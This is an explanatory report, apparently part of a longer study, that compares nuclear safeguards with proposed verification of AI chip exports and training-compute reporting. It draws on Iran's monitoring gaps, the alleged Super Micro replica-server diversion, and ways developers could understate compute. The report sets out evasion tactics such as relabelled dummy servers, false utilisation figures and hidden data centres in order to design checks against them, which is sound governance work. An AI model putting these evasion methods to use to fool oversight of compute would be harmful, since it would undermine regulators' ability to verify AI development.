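The other change was to assess each state as a whole, rather than one plant at a time. About once a year, analysts compare what the state has declared with what inspectors have found and with outside information, such as satellite images, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Some countries also voluntarily report their trade in uranium ore concentrate, and an exporter's figure gives the agency an independent second measurement of what the buyer received. If the exporter reports 50 tonnes and the buyer declares 30, the agency can ask about the difference.

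Krawec reports that a database automatically gathers news, company announcements and research papers twice a day, and that analysts then confirm or discard each entry. They spend between five minutes and an hour a day on this.

Baker found no known major failure in countries that have both ordinary safeguards and the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts to cheat this system, and an undiscovered secret plant would not be counted. States can also stay out of the Additional Protocol or stop applying it, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so.

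### How Iran's record was broken

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six world powers. The deal let the IAEA monitor more than ordinary safeguards do, including the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran then dropped its commitments in stages, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the deal altogether, along with the Additional Protocol.

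The IAEA's equipment stayed in place and kept recording until June 2022, when Iran began removing 27 cameras. The agency's board had censured Iran the day before over nuclear material at undeclared sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be a "fatal blow" to the nuclear deal if the monitoring was not restored within three or four weeks. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that he saw almost no chance of reconstructing the record after that.

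The cameras were not reinstalled. That September, the IAEA (2022) set out what restoring the record would require. Iran would have to hand over complete and accurate records, and the agency would have to check the recordings made between February 2021 and June 2022 and apply extra safeguards. Even then, the agency would struggle to confirm Iran's declared stock of centrifuges. Three years later, it considered this part of the record impossible to restore (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

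Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors knew Iran had 10,000 centrifuges when the monitoring ended, and a year later Iran shows them 12,000. The inspectors can count those machines, but they cannot tell whether Iran made 2,000 in the meantime or made 3,000 and put 1,000 somewhere else. When a seal breaks on a cylinder of uranium, the inspector still knows what the cylinder should contain, but after a gap in monitoring a centrifuge workshop, nobody outside it knows what the total should be.

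#### The missing uranium

Inspectors continued to visit Iran's known enrichment plants, so they could still track the uranium. That ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the bombing began. That contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Rauf estimates that it could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. By the agency's one-month standard, inspectors should have checked this stock again by mid-July 2025.

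Iran let inspectors back into sites that had not been bombed, and by late February 2026 they had visited all of them except an unfinished power station with no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not entered any of the bombed sites. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped the inspections again. In June, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium.

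Little had changed by November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Naharnet, 2026) reports that Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Grossi had told Iran in February that it was legally obliged to cooperate even while such threats continued.

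Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. More than a year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels where, according to Grossi, Iran probably also keeps much of its most highly enriched uranium. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, but they cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

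Earlier notice might have helped. Under a rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021, a state must send design information to the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a plant. Under the older rule, it can normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

#### Rebuilding the account

The uranium account is easier to repair than the centrifuge record because the IAEA has a recent baseline. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, points out that its data from just before the attacks include a count of tagged cylinders by quantity and enrichment level. If the cylinders have survived, inspectors can match the tags and measure the contents.

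But some of the uranium may have escaped when the bombs fell. If inspectors eventually found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 41 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. Iran could say that the bombing had scattered it, and that might be true. The inspectors would have to search contaminated rubble for traces, with unexploded bombs nearby, and might still be unable to tell. Rauf is fairly optimistic that the agency could cope, and suggests that its specialists help Iran to recover and catalogue the material. Every month without access makes the uranium harder to account for, because Iran could be moving or processing it.

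### Lessons and limits for AI

Researchers have studied this record to see whether countries could verify an agreement on AI. Baker considers rules on training large AI models with thousands of specialised chips. Compliance with them would be checked partly by mechanisms built into the chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame.

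Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear power plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

Nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors at first and later all of a state's nuclear plants, and the Iraqi failure persuaded governments to extend them further. Drawing largely on this history, Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI whose legal powers allow governments to close its gaps quickly once they want to. With this approach, governments may not act until there is a failure on the scale of Iraq's, and an AI system might do serious harm before anyone discovers the violation.

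Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one, without taking a position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". A public database of news, patents and chip shipments scores highest for feasibility, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies come next. A compulsory hardware inventory, counting AI chips as the IAEA counts nuclear material, scores low because no international body has the power to demand it.

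The tools that are easiest to introduce would also reveal the least about a dishonest operator. A public database can contain only what someone has revealed, and voluntary reports are self-reported measurements that no inspector checks. The IAEA's open-source work is useful mainly because analysts can compare its findings with declarations and inspection results.

Krawec notes that many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material. Uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, whereas a room that once held AI chips may show no sign of what they computed. Baker adds that governments currently give AI security a fairly low priority and will probably accept less cost and intrusion for it than for nuclear security, although this could change as the risks become more pressing. AI companies also worry that inspectors could see their data and software. Baker's optimism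 depends on somebody developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing them.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly, without the measurement error that hides losses at a large plant. After a gap in monitoring, inspectors could recount the chips, but they would also need to test them, since staged servers could hide missing chips from the count.

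How the chips were used is much harder to reconstruct. Plutonium that leaves a store is missing from the next balance, but a chip that spends a month on a forbidden training run is still in its rack afterwards. The trained model can also be copied without removing the original. If the usage records for that month are missing, counting the chips cannot replace them, just as counting Iran's centrifuges cannot show how many it made after the cameras were gone.

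## Dummy servers and the inspection of exported AI chips

An inspector who counts AI chips in a warehouse usually sees only servers, the metal cases that hold the chips, and identifies them by the serial numbers on their stickers. American prosecutors allege that in 2025 people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, exploited this by showing inspectors thousands of replicas while the real servers were in China.

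The United States requires a licence to send its most advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rule. Neither BIS nor the seller can watch the servers after delivery, so both rely heavily on the buyer's reports of where they are and who uses them.

### The alleged scheme

This account comes from the March 2026 indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and is an allegation except where a defendant has admitted it. Customers in China ordered servers through brokers. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, directed a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to buy the servers in its own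 name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for the journey to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that Company-1 became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers.

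The group needed false papers to get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, who check that sales obey the export rules. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Chang also helped to produce false leases for data-centre space to explain where Company-1 kept so many machines, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment.

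Assuming each server cost $300,000 and drew 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 8,300 servers. The leases had to account for the space to house them and the 83 megawatts to run them. A landlord or electricity supplier could easily say whether Company-1 had a supply of that size. Asking them directly would have tested the leases, just as writing to the bank in Singapore would have tested Wirecard's escrow accounts.

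When Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, the group filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of the servers. In December a Commerce Department officer came to check the same purchases. Before the visit, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, and one of the brokers unpacked some of the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas and boxes. Sun then made false statements to the officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). One of the defendants also posed as an assistant from a local law firm, according to the indictment, cited in Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

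### What the defendants have admitted

| Defendant | Role at Super Micro | Response to the charges |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Contractor, described by prosecutors as a "fixer" | Pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president | Pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026; trial due in March 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Taiwan | Has not appeared in court |

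Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The four counts include conspiring to break export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea is strong evidence that servers went to China illegally, but it does not prove what Liaw did or knew.

Liaw's trial was postponed from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer told the court in June that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The lawyer argued that the company's documents could help the defence.

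Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the company was a victim. Prosecutors allege that the group deceived the company's compliance staff as well as the government, which partly supports his claim.

### A "friendly" auditor

As Company-1's orders grew, the compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped Company-1's executives control what the auditors could see.

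If this is true, it is a direct case of auditor capture, because the people who wanted the sale influenced both the choice of auditor and the auditor's access to the evidence. Liaw was in charge of business development, so his success depended on sales like those to Company-1. The word "friendly" doesn't establish that the auditor knew about the replicas, since an auditor who accepted the host's choice of warehouse and opened few boxes would have been just as useful.

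Super Micro's structure also made it harder for compliance staff to resist pressure from sales. In 2024 its chief financial officer, David Weigand, was also its chief compliance officer, so the same executive was responsible for the company's finances and for stopping profitable but illegal exports.

A chip maker was more sceptical in early 2024, when it reviewed an order for its chips in 600 servers that another company was to build. It could not verify the supposed end user in Thailand, and the sale was never completed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The chip maker also stood to earn money from the order, but its reviewers did not work alongside the server maker's sales staff.

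### The board's investigation

In August 2026 Super Micro announced that an investigation led by two independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who bought restricted products. They also found no evidence that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. Super Micro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

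These findings call for caution. They cover only current managers, and Liaw had resigned in March. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the company published few details and that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein summed up its message as "nothing to see here".

The board had also cleared the company once before. EY, which had audited Wirecard, resigned as Super Micro's auditor in 2024, saying it could no longer rely on management. A director then reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. According to the prosecutors' dates, the scheme was already under way by then. The 2024 investigators also recommended replacing Weigand immediately, but he stayed until October 2026.

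On the other hand, the head of the audit committee led the 2026 investigation with a director who had recently joined the board. That director, a former Deloitte audit partner, hired outside lawyers and forensic accountants. Super Micro also had a reason to be candid, because a misleading report could make prosecutors more likely to charge it. Even so, the company commissioned and paid for the investigation, and outsiders cannot check its evidence.

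Government investigators may provide a better test. Besides the grand jury, the Securities and Exchange Commission, BIS and foreign authorities have sent Super Micro subpoenas or inquiries, according to Gerut's *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (2026). In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including two from Super Micro and one from Nvidia, over exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

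### Testing the machines instead of the labels

Switching on a few servers would have exposed the replicas, because they did not work. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, one test would have been enough. If only a tenth were, an inspector would probably have found one by testing 20 at random, as with the emptied uranium cylinders. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, because a host could put a few real ones near the door. The warehouse may lack the power to run them, so the inspector may need to take the sample to a data centre.

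Even a working server could be the wrong one. Avellar and Grunewald propose checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They suggest screening the stock by serial number and confirming a sample by attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its own identity. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Unlike a serial-number sticker, which can be moved to another machine with a hair dryer, the key stays in the chip.

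The signature proves that the named chip is switched on somewhere. To show that the chip is inside the server being tested, the inspector must also make sure the server cannot pass the question to a chip elsewhere, for instance by disconnecting the server from outside networks.

Unannounced visits would have helped less than one might expect. The group prepared the labels before the December inspection, so a surprise visit might have caught it with the wrong serial numbers on display. But some of the replicas had already been used in August, and a front company that keeps a permanent stock of well-labelled replicas needs little notice. Surprise visits are also hard to arrange abroad, where American officers may need the host government's cooperation.

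Video inspections are cheaper, but a camera would have shown the same convincing replicas. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that AI can now generate fake live video. They suggest that the auditor give unpredictable instructions during the call, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Asking staff to start a server and send its signed identity would be more useful against replicas.

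All these checks need a list of what should be there. BIS has export filings that show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but its general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory of what the buyer still holds. In terms of the nuclear material balance, BIS knows the receipts but not the closing stock. Only data centres in a special approval programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

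### Asking for named chips back

Inspectors can also check chips without travelling, by asking the owner to send them in. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would keep a register of chips and their owners and pick serial numbers at random for inspection. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to an American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation.

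This method would have worked well against diversion on the alleged scale. If a fifth of Company-1's chips had gone to China, a share consistent with the $510 million, a request for 20 chips chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of including at least one diverted chip. If only 1% had gone, the chance would have been 18%, and BIS would have needed to request about 300 chips for a 95% chance.

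A smuggler might still be able to return a chip from China before the deadline, since flights within Asia take only a few hours. But they would have to remove each requested chip from a customer's server and get it across the border unnoticed, without knowing in advance which chips BIS would choose. The embassy staff would also need to test the chip's signed identity, or they might accept another chip with the right number on it.

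The burden on honest owners looks manageable. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. Recalling 20 chips from an owner of 10,000 would affect 0.2% of them, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. Maintaining the register is harder, because a chip may pass through several resellers and BIS would need foreign companies and governments to report later sales.

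### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km between the landmark and the chip.

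A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore in 2 milliseconds must be within about 200 km of it. A reply from Hong Kong, roughly 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. The test is less clear near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 km from China, and ordinary network delays could easily be larger than the difference the landmark has to detect.

An operator can hide a chip's location by slowing its replies, but this cannot make a chip in Hong Kong appear to be in Singapore. Unusually fast connections are a bigger problem if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds, because a distant chip will then seem closer than it is. Anyone who gained control of a landmark could also falsify the timing. More landmarks near high-risk borders and a register of where each chip should be would help.

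Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Researchers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia is developing its own version, but it is optional, and a buyer that plans to send chips to China is unlikely to choose it. The Chip Security Act, a bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would make the US government require some form of location verification on exported advanced chips.

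Location checks alone might not have exposed Company-1, because they work only when a chip is installed and connected, and Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers in warehouses. A server in storage and one hidden in China both fail to reply, much as in Surat a closed factory and one hiding its emissions both sent no data.

The government could deal with this by requiring each chip to respond to a landmark within, say, 60 days of delivery. Owners whose chips did not respond would face an inspection or lose the right to buy more. Honest buyers sometimes wait months for a building or a power connection, so they would need a way to apply for more time. But storing expensive servers for long periods is unusual enough to justify an inspection, and the inspector would know which chips to switch on.

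### Who would choose and pay private auditors

BIS cannot inspect every large shipment itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as short of money and reliant on old technology, even though the government has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. They therefore suggest that BIS could accredit private firms to do many of the inspections, though no such accreditation system exists yet.

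Private auditors could add staff and technical skill quickly. Some foreign data centres might also accept a private firm more readily than an American official. But the value of the auditors' reports would depend on who appointed the auditors.

Letting each exporter hire an auditor from an approved list would be the simplest arrangement, but it would reproduce the conflict of interest illustrated by Super Micro's alleged "friendly" auditor. Exporters also have a legal reason to prefer lenient auditors. When a reseller diverts an American seller's chips, the seller is generally liable only if it knew the reseller intended to do so. The rules require sellers to investigate warning signs and forbid them to avoid learning inconvenient facts, but a seller is still safer if its auditor finds few warning signs.

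Accreditation by itself would not solve this. Gujarat's pollution auditors also needed official approval, which the regulator could withdraw, and many still invented readings. Letting the buyer choose the inspector would be worse, because a front company would then hire its own.

BIS would do better to assign an auditor at random and pay a fixed fee from a fund that exporters finance. A charge of 0.1% on Company-1's purchases would have raised $2.5 million, probably enough for many warehouse visits. Exporters would object to the charge, and BIS might need new legal powers to collect it. Random assignment also requires enough qualified firms. If only three or four could test AI servers, and all of them sold other services to chip and server makers, they would still have reasons to please those companies.

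BIS would also need to back-check a random share of the inspections, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It could test an auditor by having a cooperative exporter put a few replicas among its real servers.

Independent inspectors would still need a better test. The Commerce Department officer who visited in December 2025 did not work for Super Micro or Company-1, yet the group evidently thought relabelled replicas might satisfy a government inspector too. An accredited auditor who had the same list of serial numbers and no instructions to switch anything on could have made the same visit and reported that the servers were there.

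## What a compute facility reports and where the report can be false

An inspector can use signed chip identities and random recalls to find out where AI chips are, but not what they computed. For that, regulators rely on figures from the company that trained a model or the data centre that ran the chips.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots, could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notice must include the estimated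 compute and how the developer calculated it.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models must also document their training compute, training time and energy use, with some exemptions for open models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, examines how the regulator could check these figures.

The duties began in August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The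 unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The regulatory threshold may change. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not more detailed rules on energy reporting, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

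A 2023 US executive order required reports on very large training runs and computing clusters, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Data centres in the approval programme for chip exports still have reporting duties. According to Avellar and Grunewald, American export rules did not directly cover chips rented over the internet as of July 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate such rentals.

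| Record | Who produces it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has crossed 10²⁵ operations | AI developer | Required in the EU |
| Training compute, time and energy use | AI developer | Required in the EU, with some exemptions |
| Chip inventory and twice-yearly reports | Data centres in the American approval programme | Required in the US |
| Compute supplied to each customer | Cloud provider | Proposed |
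| Permits for large training runs | AI developer | Proposed |

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on compute for high-risk training runs, with tradable permits and random audits. Christoph argues that regulators can verify compute independently, much as they measure carbon emissions at the smokestack. But the plant usually owns the smokestack monitor, and compute regulators also depend on self-reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on self-reported compute, and that none had an independent technical way to check it.

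### One false number

The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published for developers include a simple formula:

compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × active seconds.

A chip's peak rate is the most operations it can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that rate the chip achieves on average, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data.

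Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and declares everything correctly except utilisation.

| | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Peak rate (operations per second) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Active time | 90 days | 90 days |
| Utilisation | 40% | 12% |
| Compute (operations) | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |

If all of this compute went to one training run, the false utilisation figure would make a run at three times the EU threshold appear to be just below it. An inspector could count every chip and confirm every day of use without finding an error.

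The Commission lets developers use estimates that they judge accurate to within 30%, and expects them to document their assumptions. This margin is far too small to excuse the false figure in the example, but it matters for runs close to the threshold. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could report 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, and still be within the margin. A regulator could look for estimates that cluster just below the threshold, as the auditors' readings did in Gujarat, although honest developers may also plan their runs to stay under it.

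A second calculation can test the first. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learned from). A model with 300 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. To make both calculations agree on 9.3 × 10²⁴, the developer would have to declare only about 5.2 trillion tokens, or a much smaller model. The Commission could check the model's size by examining the model, but it would need the training records to check the number of tokens.

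Erben and colleagues consider this comparison highly feasible but warn that it cannot detect fraud by itself, because the developer supplies all the figures. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and they suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. In the example, the false figure is 3.3 times too low, so even a developer that falsified only the utilisation might explain the gap away.

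### Chips and hours

A developer trying to stay below a compute limit would declare too few chips, while a company hiding illegal exports would declare too many, as Super Micro's customer allegedly did with its replica servers. A regulator can compare either figure with the manufacturer's sales records and export filings. If the regulators responsible for exports and for AI training compared the inventories they received, they could catch a company that had reported a different number to each.

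A developer can correctly report the number of chips at a site and still misreport how many were assigned to a training run. It could truthfully report 10,000 chips but claim that only 3,000 of them worked on the run, which would lower the total in the example to 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To contradict that claim, the regulator would need records of who was using the other 7,000.

A facility could under-report its hours by recording working chips as idle or under repair, much as a tampered tachograph records a moving lorry as parked. In the example, declaring 28 days instead of 90 would bring the run below the threshold. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills should show the difference. Heim, Fist and colleagues found in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers already record which hardware each customer uses and for how long, and that customers would find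 these billing records very difficult or impossible to alter.

However, some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with data centre operators. A bill from one division to another is weak evidence, and a cloud provider that depends on one large customer may cover for it, as Wirecard's trustee did. An electricity supplier has less reason to help hide the usage, and its bills would show a large difference between 28 and 90 days of heavy use.

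### Utilisation

A false utilisation figure would work like a false calibration setting on one of Surat's smokestack monitors. Electricity bills are less useful for checking utilisation than for checking reported hours, because a chip's power use does not rise in proportion to the work it does. Some cloud providers also measure how busy each chip is, and their figures could contradict the developer's.

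A regulator can also ask whether a declared utilisation of 12% makes commercial sense. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, and Heim and colleagues assume 34% in theirs. At 40%, the chips could have done the declared amount of work in 27 days, so the developer is claiming to have used 10,000 expensive chips for 63 days longer than necessary. Hardware failures or badly written software could be the cause, so the figure would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a lie.

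Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default utilisation when nobody can measure the real one. With a default of 50%, the run in the example would count as 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations unless the developer could prove a lower figure. A high default would discourage developers from losing their measurements, as the substitute values for missing readings do at American power stations.

Another option is to add a limit that does not depend on utilisation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, partly so that each can guard against errors or fraud in the other. The run in the example takes 21.6 million chip-hours, which cost the same to rent whether the developer declares 12% or 40% utilisation.

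### Customers and cloud audits

A cloud provider could record the right amount of compute under the wrong name, or divide one customer's use among several apparently unrelated companies. Lorry drivers who borrow a colleague's tachograph card similarly record real driving under the wrong name. The provider's technical records would be accurate, so an investigator would need to find out who paid the bills and who owns the companies.

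Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the compute cloud providers supply to each customer. The audits are meant for a possible future rule that would let a foreign provider buy American chips only if it limited how much compute it sold to customers outside the United States. The provider would collect its allocation logs, bills and usage data, and work out each customer's compute with the same formula. It would then compare the total with the chip-hours it had billed, and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. To limit intrusion, the audits could cover only large customers in high-risk countries.

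The audit would be more informative if it covered the provider's whole capacity. Suppose a provider with 10,000 chips reports the following for 90 days.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Customer A | 12.0 |
| Customer B | 5.0 |
| Provider's own staff | 1.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 3.6 |
| Total capacity | 21.6 |

Like a nuclear material balance, the table has to add up, so hidden work has to appear under another heading, and "idle or under repair" is an obvious one. At 40% utilisation, 3.6 million chip-hours could perform 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the EU threshold. An auditor could check this entry against repair invoices and the electricity bill.

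Under the proposal, the provider would prepare both the usage figures and the bills that support them. A dishonest provider could make the two agree, as Parmalat's staff could when they handled both the accounts and the bank's reply. The auditor should therefore ask some customers directly what they rented and paid. Even honest records from one provider would show only part of the work of a customer that used several. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

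### The kind of work

Most compute rules treat training differently from inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. If an operator recorded a training run as inference, the total compute would be right but the training figure would be too low. London train companies did much the same when they booked real ticket sales at the wrong stations.

Inference for the public leaves evidence outside the data centre. A company that says 10,000 chips spent three months answering questions should have users, revenue and heavy internet traffic. The claim is harder to test if the company says its own staff were the users.

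A facility may also misclassify some work in good faith. In newer training methods, a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, which makes much of the computing look like inference. Network records can help distinguish training from inference, but the rule must first define which category such work belongs to.

For rented chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the customer's declared purpose with its known business. A small biology laboratory that rented an unusually large number of chips would attract attention. They rate the check's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer could set up or acquire a company with a plausible need for the compute.

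### Undeclared sites

An operator can also leave a data centre out of its reports. The records from its other sites could still be accurate, just as Iraq's nuclear accounts could be accurate while it secretly enriched uranium. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the search for hidden sites as separate from checking declared work and accounting for the capacity of known data centres.

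Evidence of undeclared chips or data centres has to come from outside the company's own reports. If a manufacturer sold a company 50,000 chips and the company's declared sites hold 30,000, the company has to explain where the other 20,000 are. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre, but the heat does not show whether the data centre is training AI or forecasting the weather.

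European regulators face a further difficulty because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. But the EU's rules apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer that hides a training run must still explain the finished product. If a model performs much better than others with the same declared compute, the Commission has a reason to ask for its training records, although the developer may have found a more efficient method. Under a treaty that also covered secret models, inspectors would have no product to examine for those models.

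Employees may know about both hidden sites and false records. An employee who disobeyed instructions helped expose Volkswagen, and a KPMG partner reported that the firm had a stolen inspection list. The EU now has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to introduce, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

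### Disputes over what to count

Two people who accept every entry in a developer's records can still disagree about the total if they differ on what should count. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything that went into a project, including unsuccessful attempts, except free, open resources from other developers and work done only to reduce risks to society. The Commission's guidelines are narrower in some ways. For example, they leave out the compute used to train a "teacher" model, whose answers help train another model.

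The table applies both approaches to an invented project, assuming that the company built the teacher itself.

| Activity | Operations | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 8 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training text | 1 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10²⁴ | Excluded | Counts |
| Failed experiments | 2 × 10²⁴ | Excluded | Counts |
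| Tests for dangerous abilities | 1 × 10²⁴ | Excluded | Excluded |
| Total | | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

The project is below the EU threshold under the Commission's method and well above it under the other, even though no entry is false. Better meters would not settle the matter, just as they would not settle the dispute over warm petrol. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe similar legal gaps for developers who adapt, reuse or enlarge an existing model, or who improve its results by using more compute for inference.

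Casper and colleagues argue that narrow rules encourage developers to move work into exempt categories. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of training the teacher model it learned from. But a broad rule is harder to apply, because a company's general research may contribute to many models, and someone has to decide how much of that research to count toward each.

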